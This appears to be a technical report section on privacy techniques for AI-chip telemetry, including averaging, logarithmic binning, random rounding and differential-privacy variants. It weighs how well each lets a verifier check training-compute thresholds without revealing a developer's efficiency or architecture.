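Averaging as a privacy measure has been studied most in household electricity metering. A smart meter records a home's total consumption at regular intervals and sends it to the supplier. When someone switches on a kettle, the total rises by the kettle's power, then falls by the same amount a few minutes later. *Smart Meter Privacy* (2011) describes how software can match such changes against a library of appliance signatures to identify the appliances a household used. According to *Smart Meter Privacy with Renewable Energy and an Energy Storage Device* (2017), fine enough readings can reveal people's working hours, signs of illness and even which television channel they are watching.

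In *Influence of Data Granularity on Smart Meter Privacy*, Eibl and Engel (2015) found that an appliance's use becomes harder to detect from these jumps once the interval exceeds half the time the appliance is on. A limit there is to be expected, because an appliance that runs for at least two intervals must fill one of them completely, whenever it starts, so at least one reading shows its full power. With longer intervals, the meter may spread the appliance's energy over two readings and mix it with other consumption. *Influence of data granularity on nonintrusive appliance load monitoring* (2014) found that the sizes of jumps could still be estimated fairly well at longer intervals, even as software missed more of the jumps.

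By the same reasoning, a 20-minute pause in a training run is sure to fill at least one ten-minute window, while a two-second exchange of results between chips is sure to fill a window only if windows last a second or less. But the experiment is limited evidence. *Appliance Detection Using Very Low-Frequency Smart Meter Time Series* (Petralia, Charpentier and colleagues, 2023) points out that the experiment used a single dataset and trained and tested its classifier on the same house.

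Their own work, however, found that some appliances were detectable even from readings every 30 minutes. It compared 11 classifiers on five datasets, looking for 13 types of appliance. Three years earlier, *BMI* (2020), a study of fuel poverty, had stated that 30-minute data could show whether someone was at home but gave no reliable information about appliances. The two studies partly concern different questions. Detecting the moment when someone uses an oven requires frequent readings, but a classifier can detect that a household has an oven by combining the many faint traces that weekly use leaves in a long log. A training run also repeats itself for months, so an interval that hides it from today's software might not hide it from better software with a longer record.

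The most direct test of long windows is *The Impact of Temporal Granularity on Socio-Demographic Inference from Household Load Profiles* (Radovanovic, Schirl and colleagues, 2026). It used a year of data from a field test with 1,589 Austrian households, of which 1,208 had complete enough records. The researchers summed 15-minute readings into intervals of up to seven days. They then tested whether a classifier could use one week of data from a household outside its training set to predict eight characteristics, such as whether the home was large or had a swimming pool.

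Predictions got worse as the interval lengthened, with most of the decline between two hours and a day. Going from 15-minute to hourly readings gave these households very little extra privacy. The score for recognising a family home, on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction, fell only from 0.57 to 0.54. Beyond a day the scores levelled off, and for some characteristics they were still well above zero when the classifier had only the total for the week.

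The type of secret also mattered. Dwelling size was fairly easy to infer from coarse data, because larger homes tend to use more electricity all the time. Inferring pool use depended more on the pattern within each day. Compute efficiency is like dwelling size, since it raises or lowers every average in the log, while the length of a training step is more like pool use.

Regulators and suppliers have settled on intervals of minutes rather than days. EU rules require electricity data at least every 15 minutes and allow more frequent readings. British meters provide readings every half hour, and according to Petralia and colleagues, most existing installations record every 10 to 60 minutes. Suppliers want detailed data to forecast demand and advise customers, and Petralia and colleagues recommend that suppliers collect readings at least every 15 minutes to improve appliance detection. A verifier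 of AI training could likewise be tempted to ask for shorter windows.

### Telling training from inference

Averaging removes the evidence that best helps a verifier distinguish training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses the signal's rhythm to tell them apart, and they tested it only with one-second readings. With hourly averages, most of its 30-second windows would contain no reading.

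Kimpson and colleagues tested averaging directly, but only over windows of up to two seconds and on simulated power data. No one appears to have published an experiment on whether hourly or daily averages can distinguish training from inference. They might in some cases, because a chatbot's load should follow its customers' waking hours, while a training run's load tends to stay level for days. But a company can also run inference around the clock, for instance to generate training data, and its hourly averages might look just like those of training.

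A verifier who gives up data on the rhythm of training steps also makes evasion easier. In the simulations, only large random variations in the amount of work per step hid many training runs from the software. When the researchers tried such variations on a small language model, it needed 93 to 267% more computation to reach the same quality. Hourly averaging would hide the rhythm for a dishonest developer without requiring any extra computation.

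It is hard to find an averaging window that hides the developer's step length but keeps the verifier's evidence, because both come from the same signal. The software detects training by tracking that signal's frequency over time, which also reveals the approximate step length.

Without the rhythm, the verifier has to rely more on totals, and energy totals are weak evidence against a developer who cheats. Kimpson, Baker and Graham showed in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that the energy an operation uses depends on the data, the number format and the chip's voltage. A developer can therefore run its declared work with less energy and use the difference for hidden work. From measurements on A100 chips, they calculated that even a perfect power meter could fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity for the declared format. The figure can exceed 100%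 because the hidden work may use a faster format. The 116% is a worst case, but one schedule they constructed hid at least 41%. With the tightest extra restrictions, which included re-running the declared work under observed conditions, the worst case fell to 5.9%.

These limits depend only on total energy, so averaging does not make them worse. But it does remove the separate check on the kind of work the chips were doing. A verifier who wants both that check and hourly logs would have to classify the detailed readings inside the data centre before averaging them.

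## Rounding counters into bins

Unlike averaging, binning does not preserve exact totals. The telemetry designer fixes the bin boundaries, or edges, in advance, and each report gives only the range the value falls in. For training scale, four bins might cover totals below 10^25 operations, from 10^25 to 10^26, from 10^26 to 10^27, and above 10^27.

The example run ends at 3.1 × 10^26 operations, which falls in the third bin. A verifier learns from that label that the run passed the 10^26 threshold, while a competitor who knows the number of chips and the dates learns only that efficiency was above 13%.

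### Logarithmic bins

These bins are logarithmic. Each edge is ten times the one before, so the proportional uncertainty is the same at every size. Bins of equal width would suit training runs badly, because runs differ in size by many powers of ten. If every bin were 10^26 operations wide, a run of 10^22 would share a label with one of 9 × 10^25, while the label of a run of 3 × 10^27 would reveal its total to within about 3%. Efficiency is proportional to the total, so a competitor would also know the larger run's efficiency to within about 3%.

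They also match the compute thresholds in law, which legislators tend to set at powers of ten. According to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*, the European Commission now treats 10^23 operations as one sign that a model is general-purpose, up from 10^22 in an earlier version.

The EU already uses bins for another developer secret, the number of parameters in a model. It asks developers for this number to at least two significant figures in its *Model documentation form*, but only one class of reader receives it. The others see which of eight ranges it falls in, from "1–500M" to "over 1T". The ranges generally widen as models get larger, and a model with 1.1 trillion parameters gets the same label as one with ten trillion.

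How much a bin reveals depends on where its edges fall as well as on its width. With edges at 1, 2, 4 and 8 × 10^26, the example run would fall between 2 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^26, which puts its efficiency between 26% and 51%, a range any engineer could have guessed. With edges at half powers of ten, the run would fall between 10^26 and 3.16 × 10^26, which puts its efficiency between 13% and 40.7%. The second bin is wider, but its upper edge is just above the true total, so it gives a competitor a very good upper limit on efficiency.

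### How much one label can disclose

Binning guarantees a limit on how much a report discloses, and the guarantee does not involve probability. If a report can take only k different values, all the logs a chip could have recorded fall into k groups, and the reader learns only which group contains the real one. The report therefore discloses at most log2(k) bits, however much computing power the reader has. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a report with four bins discloses at most two bits.

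The same bound limits how much a report can help a competitor guess a secret. If the competitor's best guess has a 1% chance of being right beforehand, a four-bin report can raise that chance to at most 4%, averaged over the possible labels. *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric* (2020) argues for judging side channels by maximal leakage, which is based on the largest such improvement for any secret.

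The bits disclosed add up across reports. Ten counters with four bins each can disclose up to 20 bits per report, although correlated counters such as power and temperature usually disclose less.

### Ninety labels

Suppose the verifier wants to know promptly when a run passes the threshold, so the chips' software reports the bin of the running total at the end of each day. Ninety unrelated four-bin reports could disclose 180 bits. A running total never falls, however, so the sequence of labels depends only on how many days the total spends in each bin. The number of ways to divide 90 days among four bins is

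(93 × 92 × 91) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 129,766,

and log2(129,766) is about 17 bits.

The 17-bit bound limits the amount of information but not what that information is about. Seventeen bits is very little compared with the 13 billion readings per counter behind them, but fewer than seven bits are enough to specify a whole-number percentage from 0 to 100.

In the example run, the total is 9.7 × 10^25 at the end of day 28 and just over 10^26 at the end of day 29, when the label changes. At full speed, the 100,000 chips could perform 8.64 × 10^24 operations a day. A competitor who knows this can reason as follows:

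1. After 28 days the total was below 10^26, so efficiency was below 10^26 / (28 × 8.64 × 10^24), or 41.3%.
2. After 29 days it was at least 10^26, so efficiency was at least 10^26 / (29 × 8.64 × 10^24), or 39.9%.

Each report was accurate only to a factor of ten, but together the reports show the day the label changed, which gives the average efficiency over the first 29 days to within 1.5 percentage points. The earlier change at 10^25, on day 3, is much less informative because an uncertainty of one day is large relative to three days. It puts efficiency between 38.6% and 57.9%.

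Security researchers have studied a similar problem in programs whose running time depends on a secret. One defence, called bucketing, delays each response until one of a few fixed times. In an example from *Quantitative Mitigation of Timing Side Channels* (2019) with two buckets, an observer who saw only single responses could distinguish just two classes, but one who saw the pattern across many responses could distinguish more.

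### Fewer reports

The simplest remedy is to send fewer labels. The table shows the effect on the example run, with the same four bins throughout.

| Reports | Most they can disclose | What a competitor can deduce about efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 17 bits | 39.9% to 41.3% |
| Every week, and on the last day | 9.1 bits | 33.1% to 41.3% |
| Every 30 days | 4.3 bits | At least 38.6% |
| Only at the end | 2 bits | At least 12.9% |

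Weekly reports make the lower limit much looser but leave the upper limit unchanged, because one report falls on day 28, just before the total crosses the edge. Reports every 30 days remove the upper limit, but the first arrives just after the crossing and gives a tighter lower limit than the weekly ones. Less frequent reporting always lowers the maximum number of bits the reports can carry, but how well it hides a given run's efficiency depends on how close a report falls to the crossing.

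A single report at the end works well here, but the verifier would learn of the crossing 61 days after it happened, whereas the EU gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission. A single report also works less well for a run that ends near a bin edge. If the developer stopped after 30 days, the final label would show that efficiency was at least 38.6%.

An observer can also learn more by combining reports from several runs. Suppose the developer trains two models on the same chips at the same efficiency, one for 28 days and one for 30. The first gets a label below 10^26 and the second a label above it. From the two final reports together, the observer can place efficiency between 38.6% and 41.3%, almost as precisely as from 90 daily reports.

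### Random edges

The competitor's calculation depends on knowing where the edge is. The software could instead draw a secret edge at random between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 and keep it for the whole run. If it draws 1.5 × 10^26, the label changes on day 44. A competitor who knows only the range of possible edges can then deduce that efficiency was between 26% and 54%, which tells them little they didn't already know.

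Every "above" label still proves that the run passed 10^26. But the verifier learns this 15 days later than with a fixed edge, and would miss a run that ended between 10^26 and the secret edge. Drawing the secret edge from between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 instead would flag every run that passed 10^26, but also some that had not.

Web browsers already use bins with moving edges to report processor load. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, describes the system in *Compute Pressure Level 1* (2026). A website can request a device's processor load, for example to show fewer streams in a video call when a laptop is overloaded. The browser returns one of four states: nominal, fair, serious or critical. Browsers based on Chromium have implemented this, but WebKit, the project that develops Safari's engine, opposes it.

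A page in one tab could deliberately raise and lower the load to send a coded message to a page in another tab. To do this reliably, the first page has to find out how much work triggers a change of state. The standard therefore tells browsers to keep shifting the thresholds slightly, preferably at random intervals of two to four minutes. It also limits repeated reports. After a page has received between 50 and 100 changes within an observation window, the browser holds back further reports for five to ten seconds and then sends only the latest state.

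Moving the threshold often makes sense against an attacker who needs to know its current value, but it would be a mistake in the example run, where the rate of progress stays nearly constant for months. If the software drew a new edge between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 every day, the labels would switch back and forth between "below" and "above" from about day 29 to day 58. A competitor could count the "below" labels, of which there would be about 43, give or take two, and estimate efficiency to within about two percentage points. With a new edge every hour, the typical error would fall to less than half a point.

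### Random rounding

Drawing a new edge for every report amounts to random rounding, which engineers also call dithering. If a value x lies between the two nearest permitted figures, a and b, the software reports b with probability (x − a) / (b − a) and otherwise reports a, so it favours the closer figure. The average of many such reports approaches x.

If the permitted figures are powers of ten, the example run's total has about a 23% chance of appearing as 10^27 and a 77% chance of appearing as 10^26. A competitor could learn little about efficiency from one such report. But the report would be a poor basis for enforcing a law, because a run of 5 × 10^25, half the threshold, would have a 44% chance of appearing as 10^26.

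More reports help the verifier and the competitor equally. Random rounding is designed to preserve averages, and efficiency is an average. If each of the 100,000 chips rounded its own total at random, the average of their reports would typically give the run's efficiency to within 0.2 of a percentage point. Microsoft stores and reuses the random choices it makes when rounding Windows telemetry. This stops the rounding errors from averaging out across repeated reports from one device, but not across reports from many devices.

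Ordinary binning can have the same weakness if each chip reports its own label. Chips don't all cross a bin edge at the same moment, so the share that have crossed shows how far the average chip is from the edge. Adding up the chips' totals before binning avoids this.

### Runs close to an edge

Runs of 9.9 × 10^25 and 1.01 × 10^26 operations are almost the same size but get different bin labels. The larger run shares its label with a run nine times its size. Any legal threshold creates such cases, but binning makes them harder to handle because a verifier who sees only the label can't tell whether a run was just under the threshold or far below it.

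It also gives developers a reason to stop just below the edge. In the example, a developer who ended the run on day 28 would avoid the label by forgoing the last 3% of the computation needed to reach 10^26. There seems to be no published evidence of a developer trimming a run this way, but the loss would be small compared with the duties that follow from crossing a threshold.

Keeping the bin edge secret from the developer weakens this incentive. If the edge is drawn uniformly at random between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26, a developer that secretly continued to 1.2 × 10^26 would run a 20% risk of detection, and the risk would grow with each further day. Adding noise to the total has a similar effect but produces its own errors near the threshold.

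Another option is a separate bin for borderline runs, say from 7 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26, which would lead to a closer inspection instead of a verdict. Its width matches the 30% error that the Commission tolerates in developers' estimates. If the example run had ended after 30 days, this label would have revealed only that its efficiency was between 27% and 50%, though the inspection might reveal more. Daily reports would also undo the benefit of such a wide range, since the extra bin adds another edge whose crossing date a competitor could use.

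### Size classes in official statistics

Statistical offices have long used ranges to protect individual firms. County Business Patterns, an annual US survey, reports employment and pay by industry and area. If a county has only one steel mill, the county's number of steelworkers reveals how many people the mill employs. The Census Bureau's *County Business Patterns Methodology* explains that the Bureau used to withhold such figures and publish a size class, or range, instead.

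The Census Bureau listed 12 classes, from 0–19 and 20–99 employees up to 100,000 or more. The classes are roughly logarithmic. Above 100 employees, each class starts at 2 to 2.5 times the lower bound of the previous one.

Readers could often estimate employment more precisely than the class alone allowed, because the survey also published other figures about the same places. Headwaters Economics' *CBP Documentation* describes how the group estimates withheld employment from the numbers of employees and companies in each size class. In the data for 2018, the Bureau replaced the classes with figures that had added noise. Since the 2017 data, it has also left out any entry that covers fewer than three workplaces.

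Counting the firms in a total isn't enough when one of them dominates it. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a handbook chapter for statistical offices, describes two common tests. Under the dominance rule, a total is unsafe if the n largest firms contribute more than k% of it. Under the p% rule, a total is unsafe if the amount left after subtracting the two largest contributions is less than p% of the largest contribution.

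The handbook prefers the p% rule because it accounts for what the second-largest firm knows. In its example, an industry's total is 100,000, of which one firm contributes 50,000 and another 49,000. A dominance rule that allows the largest firm up to 90% of the total would permit publication. But the second firm can subtract its own 49,000 and conclude that its rival contributed at most 51,000, which is only 2% too high. With p set at 10, the remaining firms must contribute at least 5,000 in total (10% of the largest firm's 50,000). They contribute only 1,000, so the p% rule blocks publication.

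A statistical office usually withholds an unsafe total. It may also have to withhold a second figure so that nobody can recover the first by subtracting the published parts from a larger total. Firms can waive this protection. In foreign trade statistics, only firms that ask for protection get it, because the standard rules would remove too much of the table.

These rules would apply fairly directly to a cloud provider that reported the combined computation of all its customers. If one AI developer used 90% of the total and a rival used 8%, the rival could estimate the developer's use to within about 2%. The rules are harder to apply to a report on one training run, because one developer contributes the whole total, and a total merged with those of other developers would no longer describe that run.

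The reasoning behind the p% rule still gives a useful test for bins. The upper limit that an outsider can deduce should be at least p% above the true value. With p at 10, the single final label passes, because the true efficiency is 40% and the label sets no limit below 100%. Daily labels fail, because they let an outsider deduce a limit of 41.3%, which is only about 3% above the true value. The half-power-of-ten bin fails even with one report, because its limit is 40.7%.

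The US Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order of 4 June, directs the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to protect confidentiality by coarsening figures through rounding, grouping or ranges. They may withhold figures only as a last resort and may not add noise. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, reports that despite the ban on noise, the Census Bureau still allows random rounding with approval for each product, except for the 2030 Census.

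According to Hart, one argument for the change is that users can see what coarsening has removed and allow for it. A verifier might value this too. If the chips report accurately, a range of 10^26 to 10^27 operations is certain to contain a run's true count, whereas a noisy figure may fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

Privacy researchers mostly worry about the information lost. Desfontaines argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that without noise, future statistics will be either far less useful or very unsafe. In *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) expect the ban on noise to reduce the data available from County Business Patterns. A verifier who needs one label per training run has a much easier task than a national statistical office, which must protect millions of overlapping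 figures about small groups. Each additional counter or report makes the verifier's task more like the statistical office's.

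## Differential privacy and the question of who is protected

Binning limits how much a report discloses but doesn't control which secrets it reveals. With differential privacy, the designer first decides which logs should be hard for a reader to tell apart, and the software then adds enough randomness to make them so.

### The definition

Two logs that the guarantee makes hard to tell apart are neighbouring logs. In the usual version, two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one person's data. Let M be the mechanism, the procedure that turns a log into a randomised report. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring logs D and D′ and every set S of possible reports,

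Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The condition has to hold in both directions, so neither log can make any report much more likely than the other does. Epsilon sets the maximum ratio between the two likelihoods. Suppose a competitor thinks D and D′ are equally likely before seeing a report. If ε is 0.1, the report can make the competitor at most 52.5% sure of either one. If ε is 1, the limit is 73%, and if ε is 5, it is 99.3%.

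The US National Institute of Standards and Technology finalized its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* in March 2025. The draft (Near and Darais, 2023) describes an ε of 1 or less as a conservative choice that gives strong protection in most cases. Many real systems use values up to 20, and the draft warns that the larger values do not always give meaningful privacy.

The guarantee holds no matter how much the reader already knows. It also holds after any later processing, so the software can round a noisy figure into a bin without weakening the guarantee. But epsilons add up when the software reports repeatedly on the same data.

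### Laplace noise

The usual way to meet the definition for a single number is to add noise in proportion to the number's sensitivity, the most it can differ between two neighbouring logs. If f is the number and Δ its sensitivity, the Laplace mechanism reports f(D) plus a random amount x, drawn from a distribution with density

(1/2b) × e^(−|x|/b), where b = Δ/ε.

The noise density peaks at zero and falls by a factor of e for every distance b on either side. Replacing D with a neighbouring log moves the peak of the output density by at most Δ, so the density at any point changes by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b), which is e^ε. *Private Learning and Sanitization* (2014) gives the chance of an error larger than t as e^(−εt/Δ), which falls exponentially as t grows.

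Suppose a cloud provider rents one chip to each of 1,000 customers and reports how many of them trained a model yesterday. The true count is 212. One customer can change it by at most 1, so with ε = 1 the noise has a scale of 1, and about 5% of reports are off by more than 3.

Suppose the provider reports 213.4. The probability density at that figure is 0.123 if the true count is 212 and 0.045 if it is 211, a ratio of 2.72, or e. A rival who knows what the other 999 customers did, and starts out 50% confident that the last one trained a model, can therefore become at most 73% confident. Everyone still learns the share of customers that trained a model, about 21%, usually to within a fraction of a percentage point.

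### One developer has no crowd

In that example the customers are a crowd. The provider can publish a fact about all of them because each wants to hide only what it did itself. The logs of a training run are different, and the difficulty follows from three premises:

1. Differential privacy hides what one member contributes to a crowd while letting through accurate facts about the crowd.
2. In a training run, the members of the crowd are chips, and they all belong to one developer.
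3. The developer's secrets, such as its compute efficiency and the width of its model, are facts about all of those chips.

It follows that a report can satisfy differential privacy for every chip and still publish the developer's secrets.

Near and Darais explain that differential privacy does not prevent an inference about someone if a reader could have made it without that person's data. In their example, noisy statistics might show that most people named Joe enjoy pumpkin spice lattes. A reader can then guess that any particular Joe does too, whether or not he was in the dataset. Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020), in *Attribute Privacy*, point out that a company can lose trade secrets through such inferences even when it applies differential privacy correctly.

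In the example run, one chip's efficiency lies between 0 and 100%, so it can move the average of 100,000 chips by at most 0.001 percentage points. With ε = 1, the noise has the same scale, so a competitor would read the secret 40% almost exactly. A larger fleet would make the secret easier to read, because each chip would affect the average less and the software would add less noise.

*Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem for cloud providers that share cluster performance records. A provider may regard the proportions of different server types it owns as a business secret, and the records reveal those proportions when taken together. Lin and colleagues add that typical differential-privacy noise averages zero, so it leaves an unbiased estimate of any mean the provider wanted to hide.

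*Fed-BRDECS* (Park, Klabjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case very close to chip verification. Several companies jointly train software that sorts data into clusters, and each sends a server the number of its own records in each cluster. If the records are faulty products and the clusters are types of defect, the proportions reveal how well the company's factory runs. For a company with 5,000 records in ten clusters, noise at ε = 1 leaves a total expected error of only 0.002 across the ten proportions. This figure is calculated rather than measured in an experiment, but it needs no assumption about the sophistication of the server's methods, because the server only divides the noisy counts by 5,000.

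*Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin, 2017) describes how Microsoft collects counters from millions of Windows devices and tries to make each user blend in with many others who behave very differently. Microsoft wants to know how long people use an app on average, and no single user minds if it learns that average.

A verifier could pool data from several hundred developers and treat each company as one member of the group. But the result, like a cloud provider's combined total, would not describe any one company's run.

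### Protecting the whole fleet

Differential privacy does give some protection to groups. Start with the log D₀ and change one chip's readings at a time until all n chips have changed, which produces a chain of logs D₀, D₁, and so on up to Dₙ. Each log is a neighbour of the next, so each link in the chain can change the probability of a report by a factor of at most e^ε. Multiplying the n factors gives

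Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^(nε) × Pr[M(Dₙ) ∈ S].

This property is called group privacy. Software that protects one chip at ε protects a group of n chips at nε. The guarantee is useful when n is small. If the developer wants to hide an experiment on eight chips and the software uses ε = 0.1 per chip, the experiment is protected at ε = 0.8. For 100,000 chips at the same setting, ε is 10,000, and a limit of e^10,000 on the odds is too high to guarantee any meaningful protection.

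The designer could start with an epsilon of 1 for the whole fleet, which leaves each chip with 1/100,000. The noise on the average efficiency would then have a scale of 100 percentage points, as wide as the full range of possible values. Park and colleagues reach the same result for their factories. Hiding a company's proportions takes noise about as large as its dataset, which also spoils the counts used for clustering.

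For most pairs of logs, the n in nε overstates the privacy loss. The bound covers the case where every chip goes from idle to perfect efficiency, but the developer may only care about hiding whether its efficiency is 40% or 45%. Going from 40% to 45% changes the sum over all the chips by 5,000 instead of 100,000, so the Laplace mechanism's actual loss is 5,000ε. This is still far too much, but it suggests measuring protection by how much the secret changes instead of by how many chips change.

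### Choosing the neighbours

Near and Darais call the choice of neighbouring datasets the unit of privacy, and stress that two guarantees with the same epsilon but different units are not comparable. A designer of chip telemetry could set the unit as one second, one job, one chip or one whole run.

If neighbouring logs differ only in what the fleet did during one second, the guarantee hides a brief event, such as a single pause while chips exchange results. It does not hide the length of a training step, because with six-second steps the same pattern recurs nearly 1.3 million times in 90 days, and changing one second leaves the rest in place. A 20-minute restart covers 1,200 seconds, so its epsilon is 1,200 times larger. Some mechanisms instead protect any window of a fixed length, so a developer who wanted to hide restarts could ask for 20-minute windows.

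A job, meaning one program that the cluster's scheduler runs from start to finish, would be a better unit for a research cluster. An experiment that uses 200 chips for three hours takes 600 chip-hours, while the example run takes 216 million, so noise large enough to hide the experiment would hardly affect the total. The noise would also hide the experiment from the verifier if the verifier and the competitor see the same report. That is probably acceptable, because under group privacy the protection weakens as the number of jobs grows. If a developer split a large secret run into thousands of small jobs, the epsilon for the whole run would be thousands of times larger, and the total would reveal the run.

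The main training run is also a job, however, and hiding it would mean hiding nearly the whole total, so the designer would have to restrict the guarantee to jobs below a certain size. The scheduler can complicate this by recording a run that stops and restarts 50 times as 51 jobs.

When the unit of protection is one chip, the guarantee is meant to hide whether a particular chip was faulty, idle or doing something different from the rest. It does not hide what the chips have in common. Even the protection for one chip is doubtful, because chips in a training run work in step, so a reader can infer what one was doing from its neighbours. Bai, He and colleagues (2026) describe the same weakness in medical data in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*. Removing a patient's record may not hide that the patient had an infectious disease if the records of close relatives show that the relatives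 had it.

Finally, the designer could treat any two possible logs of a run as neighbours. This protects the architecture, the efficiency and everything else in the log, but it protects training scale equally well. With ε = 1, even a yes-or-no answer about whether the run passed 10^26 would have to be wrong at least 27% of the time, either for runs above the threshold or for runs below it. With ε = 5, the error could fall to 0.7%, but the guarantee would then also allow a report that showed with near certainty whether efficiency was 40% or 45%.

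None of these units fits a verifier's problem well, because the first three protect things the developer cares little about and the last hides the one thing the verifier needs to learn. Researchers have proposed other privacy definitions for secrets about a whole dataset, but nobody appears to have published a version for AI chip logs.

### Protection that depends on distance

Metric differential privacy gives strong protection to pairs of values that are close together and less to pairs that are far apart. The designer chooses a distance function E, and the mechanism has to satisfy

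Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^E(x, x′) × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

for any two values x and x′. The distance takes the place of epsilon, so a small E means strong protection. Xiang, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *Linear and Range Counting under Metric-based Local Differential Privacy*, give the example of age. People may not mind revealing whether they are adults or children, but they may want to hide their exact month of birth. Location services use a version in which E is proportional to geographical distance, so that an app can learn roughly where someone is without learning the address.

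A verifier needs roughly the same thing from compute efficiency. Let x and x′ be two possible values of the run's efficiency, in percentage points, and let E be |x − x′| / 5. Laplace noise with a scale of five points meets this definition. A report can then shift a competitor's odds between 40% and 45% by a factor of at most 2.72, which helps keep the developer's exact efficiency secret. The verifier needs to know whether the example run passed the threshold, which it did if its efficiency was above 13%. A report can shift the odds between 13% and 40% by a factor of more than 200, so the verifier can still get a fairly clear answer.

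The definition works here because the verifier needs to make a much coarser distinction than the competitor does. It would fail for the 30-day run, where the verifier has to tell 38.6% from 40%, because the definition protects that pair more strongly than the pair 40% and 45%.

Relaxing the guarantee for distant values can also make statistics much more accurate. Xiang and colleagues studied counts of people whose values fall in a given range. Under ordinary differential privacy, when each person's device adds the noise, the best known error grows with the number of possible values. They eliminated that growth by using a suitable distance function.

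However, someone has to choose the distance, which Lin and colleagues list as a drawback. The choice is easy enough for a single number such as training scale, where the designer could use the ratio between two totals, so that runs of 10^25 and 10^27 operations get the same protection in proportion to their size. For a log with several counters, the designer would have to decide, without an answer from the mathematics, how many points of efficiency are "as far" as a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic.

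### Pufferfish: naming the secrets

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala's Pufferfish framework (2014) lets the designer name the secrets directly. It has three ingredients: a set of possible secrets, a list of pairs of secrets that a reader should not be able to tell apart, and a set Θ of probability distributions that could have produced the data. *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) describes each distribution θ in Θ as a belief that an adversary might hold about the data. For every pair of secrets s and s′ on the list, every θ and every report w, the mechanism must satisfy

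Pr[M(X) = w | s, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X) = w | s′, θ].

The original definition treats only the noise as random, but this one also treats the log, X, as random. Seeing the report therefore multiplies a competitor's odds of s against s′ by at most e^ε, provided that the competitor's beliefs are in Θ.

For an AI chip, s might be "the model sends every word through all its layers in full" and s′ "the model routes words to specialised sub-networks". Suppose the software reports average traffic on the links between chips, and experts believe this average is equally likely to be anything from 100 to 110 gigabytes per second for the first kind of model, and anything from 130 to 140 for the second. Turning the first distribution into the second means moving every value by 30. The Wasserstein mechanism uses that shift as the sensitivity and adds Laplace noise with a scale of 30/ε. More precisely, for every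 pair of secrets, it finds the way of turning one distribution into the other that keeps the longest move as short as possible. Zhang and colleagues warn that this is usually too slow to compute in practice.

A figure needs no noise if it has the same distribution under both secrets. For example, if temperature were unrelated to the choice between the two designs, the software could report it exactly.

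The experts' beliefs would have to come from measurements of many real runs. Rahman and Tajdari's recordings are a possible start, since they cover 93 distinct training workloads, 59 of them disguised. But the recordings come from small machines, and developers don't share comparable logs of their largest runs.

### Attribute privacy: protecting a column

Kifer and Machanavajjhala noted that researchers had paid little attention to formal guarantees for business data, and left the protection of secrets about whole datasets as an open problem, which Zhang and colleagues took up. They treat a dataset as a table with a row for each record and a column for each attribute. Differential privacy protects a row in this table, while attribute privacy protects a fact about a column.

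In a chip log, each row might hold one chip's readings for one minute and each column one counter. Let g be a function of a sensitive column Xᵢ, such as the average activity of the tensor cores in 8-bit arithmetic. The developer picks sets of values that should be hard to tell apart, say A for "below 10%" and B for "above 50%". Dataset attribute privacy then requires that, for every set T of possible reports,

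Pr[M(X) ∈ T | g(Xᵢ) ∈ A, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X) ∈ T | g(Xᵢ) ∈ B, θ] + δ.

This is Pufferfish with a particular kind of secret, plus a small allowance δ for rare failures. A second version, distributional attribute privacy, replaces g(Xᵢ) with φᵢ, a parameter of the process that generated the column:

Pr[M(X) ∈ T | φᵢ ∈ A, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X) ∈ T | φᵢ ∈ B, θ] + δ.

The two versions suit different secrets. A hospital may want to hide what share of its own patients have a disease, even if everyone knows how common the disease is in the population. A drug company may want to hide how well its drug works in general, which any one trial can only estimate from a sample of patients. Likewise, one developer may want to hide how much 8-bit arithmetic it used in a particular run, while another may want to hide the standard recipe it uses for every run.

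Zhang and colleagues also provide a practical mechanism for data that roughly follows a bell curve. Let Δ be the largest difference that the secret makes to the expected value of the report F. The software adds bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise with variance

σ² = (cΔ/ε)² − Var(F | g), where c = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

The last term is how much F varies when the secret stays the same. This variation already confuses a competitor, so the software subtracts it and adds no noise if the result is negative.

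Suppose the verifier wants the average power per chip, and switching to 8-bit arithmetic would change it by 10 watts. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.001, c is about 3.8, so the report needs a total spread of 38 watts. If power already varies by 20 watts between otherwise similar runs, the software adds noise with a standard deviation of 32 watts, less than 5% of a 700-watt average. If power varies by 40 watts, the software can report the true average.

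This works because power is only loosely related to the secret. Efficiency and training scale are a harder case, because each can be inferred from the other. With ε = 1, hiding a five-point difference in efficiency requires Laplace noise of about an eighth of the total, whichever definition the designer uses.

### How much these definitions gain

In *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms*, Chen and Ohrimenko (2022) tested a privacy definition closely related to attribute privacy on US census records from 1994. They released five statistics about groups of 100 people, including average age, weekly working hours and the number of women. They aimed to hide differences of up to ten percentage points in the share of the group earning more than $50,000.

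With ε = 1, group privacy for all 100 people produced a combined error of about 1,540 across the five statistics, compared with 35 for the new mechanism. A version that added noise only in the direction in which the secret moves the statistics, and counted natural variation toward the protection, reduced the error to 13.

The researchers then attacked their own releases. Without noise, a simple classifier could tell in three cases out of four whether a group had 45% or 55% high earners. With noise at ε = 0.1, its success rate fell to nearly 50%, no better than guessing.

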